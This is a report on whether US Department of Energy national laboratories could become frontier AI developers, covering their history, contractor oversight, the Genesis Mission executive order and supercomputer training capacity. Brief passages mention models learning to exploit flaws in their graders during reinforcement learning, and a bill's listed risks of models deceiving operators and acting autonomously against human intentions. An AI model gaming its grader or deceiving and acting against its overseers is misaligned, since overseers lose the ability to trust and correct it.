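# United States Department of Energy National Laboratories as Developers of Frontier AI Models

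## What the national laboratories are and who controls them

The United States Department of Energy (the Department) owns 17 national laboratories. They range from a small materials laboratory at a university in Iowa to the sites in New Mexico and California where scientists design nuclear weapons. The laboratories house several of the world's fastest supercomputers, and since November 2025 the Department has enlisted all 17 in the Genesis Mission, a programme to build and use AI for science and national security. They may therefore be turning into developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable in the world), or they may remain mostly users of what companies build. In either case, it matters who can direct a laboratory and what happens to the people in charge when something goes wrong.

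### From the bomb project to the Department

The army built Los Alamos and Oak Ridge during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that produced the atomic bomb. Argonne grew out of the project's reactor work at the University of Chicago. The government had money and land but few scientists of its own, so it hired universities and companies to run sites it owned.

Congress gave this work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946. The Commission made weapons and promoted nuclear power. A 1954 act ended the government's exclusive use of atomic energy, according to the Department of Energy, and the Commission began regulating the new commercial industry as well. In 1974 Congress split up the Commission, giving regulation of civilian reactors to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to an energy agency that became part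 of the new Department in 1977. The Department has overseen nuclear safety at most of its sites since then.

Three of the 17 are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives. The Commission founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Sandia, which split off from Los Alamos in the late 1940s, engineers most of the other parts of a warhead. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created in 1999 as a separately organised agency inside the Department. Ten others belong to the Office of Science. This office conducts most of the Department's basic research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Outside scientists apply for time on these ten laboratories' accelerators, X-ray sources and computers. The last four work on reactors, energy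 technology and the cleanup of old weapons sites.

Secret and open work overlap more than the organisation chart suggests. Oak Ridge also does classified work, and in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Livermore, NNSA praises a cancer drug candidate alongside warhead components. Spending does lean towards weapons. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background paper for Congress, puts federally funded research spending at the 16 contractor-run laboratories at $21.3 billion for fiscal year 2024, with the three weapons laboratories accounting for half.

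| Laboratory | Part of the Department | Contractor | Federal research spending, FY2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 3,918 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,189 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle | 2,091 |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 1,586 |
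| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | 1,140 |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne | 1,076 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 748 |
| SLAC | Office of Science | Stanford University | 527 |
| Fermilab | Office of Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 424 |
| Thomas Jefferson | Office of Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 182 |
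| Princeton Plasma Physics | Office of Science | Princeton University | 136 |
| Ames | Office of Science | Iowa State University | 39 |
| Idaho | Office of Nuclear Energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | 1,594 |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Energy-technology office | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 848 |
| Savannah River | Office of Environmental Management | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 250 |
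| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Energy-technology office | None (federal staff) | Not in Gallo's list |

### Public property, private employer

Federal employees run only one of the laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the others under management and operating contracts. Some contractors are universities, and others are companies that several institutions set up to run a laboratory. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the non-profit Battelle. A physicist at Los Alamos therefore works for Triad and is not a civil servant, which frees Triad from many federal limits on pay and hiring.

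The contract's finances differ greatly from those of an ordinary purchase. The fullest account is *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Department repays the contractor's allowable costs whether or not the contractor finishes the work, and also pays a fee, which is the contractor's profit. The contract has no total price fixed at signing, and its value depends on how much the Department puts into it each year from its appropriation. The contractor draws the money directly from federal accounts and enters its costs in the Department's books every month.

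The 16 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres. Under federal purchasing rules, such a centre exists to meet a long-term need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. It gets unusual access to government and company data, but may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Gallo traces a long-running worry about "mission creep", including a 1995 task force's warning against expanding the Department's laboratories into fields that others already covered well. Companies that train AI models and sell access to them already cover general-purpose AI. A laboratory that wants to train its own frontier model would need a reason why these companies cannot do the job, such as secret data or a scientific use with no market. The rule does not forbid the attempt, but competitors could object that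 they already do this work.

### Grades, fees and lost contracts

The Department steers its contractors through yearly plans and grades. Each laboratory helps write its own plan. Berkeley Lab (2026), for example, says it proposes specific outcomes for the coming year, which the Office of Science reviews and approves.

The DOE Office of Science grades its ten laboratories on eight goals, from 0 to 4.3, with matching letter grades. A B+ means "meets expectations". The offices that pay for research grade the scientific goals, and their votes are weighted by how much they spend. The site office, a group of federal staff at the laboratory, grades safety, business systems, maintenance and security. On the DOE Office of Science's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card*, research earned an A−, safety a B+ and the contractor's leadership a B. GAO found that in the decade to 2016, contractors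 earned no extra fee for grades above a B+ in operations, which include safety. Poor safety could still lose them money. Officials explained that they wanted contractors to spend savings on science once their systems were good enough.

NNSA rates its contractors on six goals, using words as grades. Its fiscal year 2026 plan for Livermore put $59.8 million of fee at risk, which is small compared with the $2.2 billion of research in the table. Weapons work determines 40% of that fee, and another 15% depends on safety, security, finance, legal work, computing, emergency planning and purchasing combined. Safety and security can affect more than that 15%, because NNSA expects safe work under every goal and may cap the contractor's ratings after a serious accident or security failure. A single federal official makes the final decision on the fee. Only one objective mentions AI, requiring the contractor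 to explore and expand its applications, and none concerns the safety of AI systems.

Most contractors earn most of the performance fee available to them. *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, from the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, reports that Livermore's contractor earned 91% for fiscal year 2025, or $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million. Triad, the Los Alamos contractor, earned 89%, although NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for the laboratory recorded continuing problems with work planning and with how staff carried out operations. WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reports 94% for Argonne and 91% for Fermilab. GAO's median for 2006 to 2016 was also 94%. The percentages alone don't show whether such consistently high scores come from good contractors or lenient graders.

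The Department can impose much larger penalties. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed improperly burst at an underground repository in New Mexico. The contractor kept about $6.3 million of a possible $63.4 million fee. That amount was for work on behalf of other agencies, and NNSA could not take it back. The contractor also forfeited the extra contract years it had earned, and NNSA put the contract out to bid. NNSA estimated that the seven further years the contractor could have earned were worth about $17 billion in work and up to $500 million in fees. Triad won the contract in 2018.

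Even so, the public paid most of the cost. GAO put the cost of recovering from the accident at more than $600 million, about ten times what the Department withheld from the two contractors involved. The University of California, a partner in the ousted contractor, is also a partner in Triad.

Such changes are rare and slow. Contracts run for up to five years and the Department can renew them; Pacific Northwest has operated under the same one since 1964. Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that Argonne's contractor would stay for another five years from October 2026, and NNSA extended Livermore's contract without competition in 2025. Gallo cites a 2009 Department estimate that a competition takes about 18 months of staff time and costs each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The Department added that new contractors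 had mostly done no better than the old ones.

### The chain of authority

A laboratory director answers to the contractor's board as an employee and to the Department as the person running its property. The chain of command above the site office depends on the type of laboratory. For a weapons laboratory, it runs through the NNSA administrator to the Secretary of Energy. For an open-science laboratory, it runs through the director of the Office of Science and then the Under Secretary for Science to the Secretary. The Department names the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, as director of the Genesis Mission, so he leads a programme that includes three weapons laboratories outside his chain of command.

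The Senate confirms the Secretary, and both houses of Congress vote on funding each year, mainly through the act that the Congressional Research Service tracks in *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations*. Laboratory directors have some freedom, because each laboratory may spend a share of its budget on research it chooses. For fiscal year 2025, the Department of Energy (2026) counted 2,648 such projects worth $1.01 billion, or 4.25% of the laboratories' cost base. The average was about $380,000 per project, which is enough to try out an idea but far less than a frontier training run costs.

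The Department's inspector general and GAO both audit this system. The inspector general works independently of the Department's managers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit* of Livermore's costs for 2021 questioned more than $63 million in management fees. GAO reports to Congress and has kept parts of the Department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities since 1990. Both publish findings, but neither can dismiss a contractor or halt an experiment. The Secretary or Congress decides whether to act.

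People who study the system disagree about whether the Department supervises too little or too much. Since 2002 it has relied increasingly on contractors to monitor themselves and share the results. GAO's *Risk-Informed Oversight and Clearer Expectations for Assurance Systems Would Improve Accountability* (2026) found that field offices at cleanup sites, which use the same kind of system as the laboratories, judged it effective on unclear grounds while also reporting recurring problems. Gallo, however, quotes a joint complaint from three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, that hundreds of site-office staff second-guess routine decisions. The Department has lately leaned towards the view that it supervises too much. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced a rewrite of operating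 rules to remove "unnecessary barriers", though the Department promised to keep safety and security standards rigorous.

### Why weapons laboratories own supercomputers

Nobody can watch the inside of a nuclear weapon as it explodes, so designers have calculated what happens there since the 1940s. A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates, in small time steps, how the pressure, heat and neutrons in each cell affect its neighbours. Smaller cells make the simulation more precise but require much more computation. Halving their width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, so the total work increases about sixteenfold.

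The demand for computing grew sharply after 1992, when the United States stopped underground nuclear testing. The weapons laboratories still had to judge every year whether ageing warheads would work. From the mid-1990s the Department bought them increasingly large computers, so that simulation, together with old test data and smaller experiments, could replace the tests. Livermore's El Capitan is one of these computers. It topped the world supercomputer ranking in November 2024 and June 2025, and NNSA moved it to a classified network in 2025 for weapons work. The Office of Science also bought very large computers for open research, including at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

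The laboratories' claim to be AI developers begins with computers that the government bought for physics. Training an AI model also means doing arithmetic on thousands of linked processors, and the newest of these computers use chips suited to it.

### How a large model is made

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers build one in stages, and different organisations can do different stages.

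In pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the model's error, or loss, is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The method also works on protein sequences, instrument readings and simulation output, and the laboratories hold plenty of such data that companies lack.

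Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as worked answers to questions in reactor physics, and usually takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. Much of current models' skill in mathematics and programming comes from this stage. It can also produce a familiar fault, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the grader when that scores better than doing the task.

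Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. Many commercial developers keep their weights secret and sell access, while others release open-weight models that anyone may download. A program called an agent can run either kind of model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a database search or a request to start a simulation. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and this repeats until the task is done. In a laboratory, the command might go to a scientific instrument, where a mistake has physical consequences.

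Laboratories can therefore be developers to different degrees. A laboratory that pretrains a model chooses what goes into it. One that fine-tunes another developer's weights inherits that developer's choices and any undiscovered flaws. One that only buys access to a model can do little more than test its outputs.

The national laboratories might be more careful AI developers than companies, because they have no shareholders and their staff have worked around deadly materials for eighty years. Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student. But the Department of Energy, which grades the laboratories on safety, also wants results from them, and has promised on its *Genesis Mission* site to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

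## The Genesis Mission and the proposals before it

Scientists at the laboratories proposed a national AI programme years before the Genesis Mission. In 2019 the laboratories held town halls that drew more than 1,000 researchers, and a report on AI for science followed in early 2020. The report set out a decade of work on models that could replace slow simulations, steer experiments and sort through the output of large instruments. A second report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in 2023, after large language models had become widely known. It included foundation models for science among its six approaches.

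Neither report came with funding. Laboratory staff write such reports to persuade the Department, which then has to persuade Congress. In November 2023 Argonne and a group of other research centres and companies took a cheaper step and founded the Trillion Parameter Consortium. Its members want scientific models with a trillion or more parameters (weights), and they share methods for preparing data, training models and testing them. The consortium does not pay for training, so each member has to find its own computers and budget.

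### FASST and its bills

In 2024 the Department combined these ideas into a proposal called FASST, short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. It had four parts: preparing scientific data for training, buying computers, building models, and adapting the models to particular problems. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) put the president's budget request at $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the programme would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

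Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish the programme on 10 July 2024, six days before the Department of Energy published *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have given the Department three years to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science and national security. The original version authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It also called for at least 500 new researchers and at least eight AI centres at laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

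The bill's sponsors assumed that large models could be dangerous. Under their definition, a foundation model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The bill therefore paired the instruction to build such models with a programme to evaluate and reduce their risks. These included helping to generate nuclear-weapons information, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. The revised version that the Senate energy committee approved in November 2024 added vulnerability to hackers who compromise a system's data to the list.

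The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). AGORA also lists as defunct a second bill, from September 2024, which would have given the Department $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030. The Department was still collecting public comments on FASST in November 2024. FASST never got beyond the planning stage, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

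### Executive Order 14363, section by section

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission. Section 1 of the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and sets out a plan to use federal data to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents" that test hypotheses and automate research. The order calls for models of particular sciences, whereas the FASST bill had aimed at the leading edge of AI in general. The laboratories could deliver all of these models without training a frontier model.

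Under Section 2, the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within the Department and may hand daily operations to a senior political appointee. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) identifies the science adviser as Michael Kratsios, who shares the leadership with Darío Gil, the mission's director.

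Section 3 tells the Secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for the whole mission. It must provide six things:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents and software for analysing results
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for each scientific field the mission covers
- secure access to datasets
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

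Section 4 requires a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges for the Platform to work on, in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The Secretary must update the list every year. Most deadlines in the order are a set number of days after its signing.

| Deadline | Date | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges; he then has 30 days to review them and coordinate a longer list |
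| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available, including from companies |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from outside the Department |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' ability to run experiments and manufacturing under AI direction |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
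| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Most of these deadlines are for a list, a plan or a review. Only the demonstration due at 270 days requires working technology. The Secretary need only "seek to" achieve it, and only if Congress has provided the money.

Section 5 covers data, partners and intellectual property. The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies and universities. Outside partners must follow strict rules on cybersecurity and data access, and comply with the laws on classified information, privacy and exports. The Department must also vet everyone who wants to use the Platform. The Secretary must set clear policies on who owns and may license what the mission produces, including inventions from AI-directed experiments, but the order does not favour any particular policy. None of these tasks has a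 deadline.

Section 6 lists what the annual report must cover, including the state of the Platform, its users, partnerships and scientific results. Section 7 makes carrying out the order depend on available appropriations and gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

### Hazards from the models

The order's safeguards are all security measures, which protect data, models and computers from theft, hacking and unauthorised use. The word "risk" appears only in "risk-based", which describes security measures. The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before scientists use it, to limit what an agent may do in a robotic laboratory, or to report accidents. The closest it comes is the 240-day review, which must consider the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. Unlike the FASST bill, the order does not address deception or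 autonomous action, although it gives AI agents a much larger role.

The order does not cancel any existing safety rules. It applies "consistent with applicable law", so a robotic laboratory that handles plutonium must still meet nuclear safety requirements. The Department of Energy can also do more than the order requires. Its slides from March 2026 show a "Safety and Security" team in the group that develops models for the Platform, alongside a team for "AI Self Improvement". But the order does not require the safety team, so the Department could disband it without violating the order.

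### The first year

The order supplied no money, so the Department began with funds and plans it already had. In December 2025 it announced $320 million in awards, mainly to laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of them had first opened for applications in 2024. A July 2025 budget law paid for part of the awards. It gave the Department $150 million for steps towards "self-improving" scientific models, mostly for cleaning and preparing data, and gave NNSA another $115 million for AI.

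Two of the December awards pay for core parts of the Platform. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which aims to build self-improving models for several fields of science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for researchers elsewhere.

The Department also signed initial agreements with 24 companies that December, and in February 2026 it launched the Genesis Mission Consortium (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The consortium matches laboratories with companies and universities, and runs working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research organisation RTI International, administers it. According to IFP, members are supposed to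 contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens (in effect, free use of their models) in return for access to the Department's data, experts and facilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer NVIDIA are among the companies that have signed agreements with the Department.

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), from the mission's first anniversary, values the partners' contribution of tools and computing at $2.5 billion. That is more than eight times the $293 million the Department offered in the mission's main research competition.

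The competition opened in March 2026 with two sizes of award. Phase I gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show quantitatively that AI improves a particular piece of research. After about six months, the Department of Energy decides whether the team may compete for Phase II, which is worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. Larger teams could apply for Phase II directly. According to the fact sheet, the competition covers 21 challenges, but the Department's slides show 17 topics from the challenge list and four general ones, such as cybersecurity. NNSA is handling the security challenges separately.

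More than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks. On 22 July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 winning projects at 342 institutions. Universities lead 168 of the projects, laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest award is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, four times the advertised maximum. The projects were selected only for negotiation, which the Department could still cancel.

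On 8 October, the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). It gave the new total as 297, although adding these 18 projects to the previous 278 makes 296. The November fact sheet also gives the total as 297, and the number of institutions as 369.

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and connected that sum to the 278 projects. The projects came out of the Department's $293 million competition, so most of the $5 billion must be for other work across the government. On the same day, NASA (2026) announced that it was joining the mission.

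The Department of Energy's undated list of 33 challenges says "over 15" agencies developed them, while the 24 November fact sheet lists 20 participating agencies. Some agencies may have participated without helping to develop the challenges.

The Department had published 26 challenges in February. Most of those added since then cover subjects outside its usual work, such as childhood cancer, veterans' health, drug discovery and data from space missions. The Department also removed or renamed some nuclear challenges. One, whose original name is not on the new list, aimed to use AI to automate safety analyses at hazardous nuclear sites and halve the time spent on planning and documentation.

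### The "Super Intelligence" label

The Department called the technology AI in its July announcement but had switched to "Super Intelligence (SI)" by October, and the November fact sheet calls the mission's new machine at Oak Ridge an "SI supercomputer". The Department applies this label to software that designs microchips, predicts how enzymes behave or tunes particle accelerators, whereas AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

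Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. In July Gil looked forward to what is possible "when AI and science advance together", and in October he praised what is possible "when SI is integrated with scientific expertise". Several project titles in the October announcement still contain "AI". Anyone who takes "SI" literally will greatly overestimate what the laboratories have built.

### Doubling the productivity of research

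The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. McKenzie traces it to a Department press release, and it does not appear in the executive order. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Productivity is output divided by input, so the goal means little until someone defines scientific output and the starting level. Published papers are easy to count, but AI can help scientists write twice as many without a matching increase in discoveries.

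A congressman asked Gil in December 2025 how long the mission would take. Zhang reports that Gil gave no timeframe but named several ways to judge success: the amount of computing available for AI, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. The Department could improve on all four without any increase in discoveries. The annual report required by the order comes closer to measuring discoveries, since it must describe "measurable scientific advances", but it does not have to compare them with a baseline.

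At the same hearing Gil said that AI models can already run 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. The slow parts of research limit the total gain, however. A model can propose a new alloy in seconds, for example, but someone still has to make and test it. If AI makes a share *f* of a project's work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). To double the overall speed, AI has to cover 50.5% of the work if *s* is 100, and still just over 50% if *s* is 10,000. The share of the work that AI can take on therefore matters most, which is a good reason for the order's interest in robotic laboratories.

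Gil accepts that AI does not suit every problem. He thinks some fields lack the data and others need methods that do not exist yet, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). He looks for problems with good "scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. If only some fields qualify, they would have to more than double their output to make up for the rest.

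Critics have focused on the choice of challenges. IFP supports the mission but argues that it has too many goals, noting that the Manhattan Project had one. It wants the Department to pick a handful of challenges and state what each should achieve. Some already have targets, such as building reactors in half the time. Others are vaguer. IFP describes the electricity-grid challenge as aiming for "at least" a 10% improvement in cost and reliability, but the Department of Energy's slides say "up to 10 percent", which a 1% improvement would meet. IFP was writing about the list of 26 challenges, which the Department had lengthened to 33 by November.

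Another criticism is that most public descriptions of the mission play down its work on nuclear weapons and national security. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, counted seven of the original 26 challenges as this kind of work, including speeding up weapons work and tracing smuggled nuclear material. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scoles that AI is the next step in the weapons laboratories' long use of computers and that nobody is proposing to let it launch weapons. But the secrecy of this work makes the productivity goal harder to check. In an article that McKenzie quotes, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote that AI-assisted science should produce results, data and code "available for public scrutiny", a standard that weapons research cannot meet.

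Some critics worry that the mission might displace other research. Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman who welcomed the mission, warned at the December hearing that cuts elsewhere in the Department would damage the mission. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

IFP also questions whether the laboratories should build many models. Companies have more money, computing power and AI specialists, and have led the development of scientific models so far. IFP wants the Department to fund a new model only if it adds something, for example by using data that only the laboratories hold, giving scientists practice in building models, or releasing weights that anyone can use. It also thinks many of the challenges will need specially built models because general-purpose language models will not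 be enough. The Department is pursuing both routes through a competition that pays teams to develop new scientific tools and promises them access to models from its industry partners.

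## Whether the laboratories have the computing power for frontier training

IFP says that companies have more computing power than the laboratories. The gap matters only for some purposes, because many scientific models need a small fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs.

### What counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer has produced a general-purpose model that performs about as well, across a wide range of tasks, as the best model anywhere at the time. It must also have trained that model itself, using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This definition excludes organisations that spend heavily on a weather model or a mediocre chatbot, and those that fine-tune somebody else's weights.

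Lawmakers prefer to count training operations because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, while nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These laws may not bind federal laboratories.

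These thresholds are fixed, but the computing used to train frontier models keeps growing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A laboratory that can carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 may therefore still be well behind the frontier.

### How long a training run takes

The standard estimate for the size of a pretraining run is:

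operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the weights they use are called active parameters. For each training token, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how to change the weights. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

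The time this takes depends on the hardware:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

The last term is well below 1 because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. About 35% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

NVIDIA rates its Blackwell-generation B200 chip at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 35% of that speed, 10,000 chips would perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and complete 10²⁶ operations in about 147 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 15 days at the same efficiency, though efficiency is harder to maintain at that size.

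Advertised speeds can be much higher. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on U.S. Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* gives the company's figure of 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second) for two planned machines at Argonne with a total of 110,000 Blackwell chips. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per chip, almost nine times the speed in the example. It matches NVIDIA's rating for 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros, which developers rarely use in pretraining. Using this speed in the formula would give 17 days for 10,000 chips instead of 147.

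The formula also covers only the final pretraining run. Developers need additional computing power for reinforcement learning, failed runs and the many small experiments they use to decide how to set up the final run.

### The machines

The Department has four very large machines in use as of early December 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists three of them, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, as the second, third and fourth fastest in the world on the November TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year. A Chinese machine in Shenzhen is first.

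The table applies the formula to each machine. The times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 35% of the manufacturer's rated speed, with the whole machine training one model without interruption. Chip counts are approximate.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status, December 2026 | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 AMD MI250X | Running since 2022 | 230 |
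| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 Intel Max | Running; open to researchers since 2025 | 60 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 45,000 AMD MI300A | Running; classified since 2025 | 75 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running since 2026 | 330 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Planned | 147 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Planned | 15 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery due in 2028 | Unknown |

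In theory, the laboratories could already pass California's threshold. Aurora could do it in two months if Argonne turned away every other user and the chips matched their rated performance in training.

Lux is the Genesis Mission's first machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to have it running in early 2026. AMD, the chip designer paying for part of it, later expected funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 list in 14th place on 16 November. The Department of Energy says it brought Lux online "in less than a year", which is quick for a government supercomputer but slower than originally planned.

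Equinox was due even later. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave 2026 as the expected delivery date, and Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Argonne was aiming for the first half of that year. Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". The Department's anniversary fact sheet of 24 November reports only one AI machine deployed under the mission, so Equinox was probably not running by then.

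Solstice matters most for frontier training because it would have ten times as many chips as Equinox. Verdict describes both as designed to train "large-scale frontier models" with NVIDIA's software. Argonne's page gives no completion date. The Department has asked for $1.2 billion to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). In the meantime, the Department's researchers are supposed to get access to Oracle's cloud computers.

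NNSA is planning two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos, with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips (Department of Energy, *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*, 2026).

### Why a fast simulation machine can train slowly

The TOP500 ranking is a poor guide to training speed. It measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Physicists need that precision because a simulation repeats its calculation millions of times, and small rounding errors can build up. Training works with much less precise numbers because each step only has to move the weights in roughly the right direction, so developers use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and can be processed much faster on a suitable chip.

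Recent chips are much faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, each Lux chip performs 78 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and 5,000 trillion in 8-bit. Frontier is about six times faster than Lux on the TOP500 test. But Frontier's older chips are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so its rated speed stays at about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, while Lux reaches 2 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit. With 8-bit training, Lux could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about 165 days, well before Frontier could, using roughly a tenth as many chips.

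A machine's speed also depends on how much data its chips have to fetch. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan at 17.4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on a second benchmark with much more memory traffic and communication, about 1% of its 1,809 petaflops on the main test. Training falls somewhere between the two, and the network often limits its speed. In many simulations a chip mostly exchanges data with the chips handling neighbouring cells, but in training all the chips must combine their results before each change to the weights, so one slow link can hold up the entire machine. A model too large for one chip needs further exchanges within every step.

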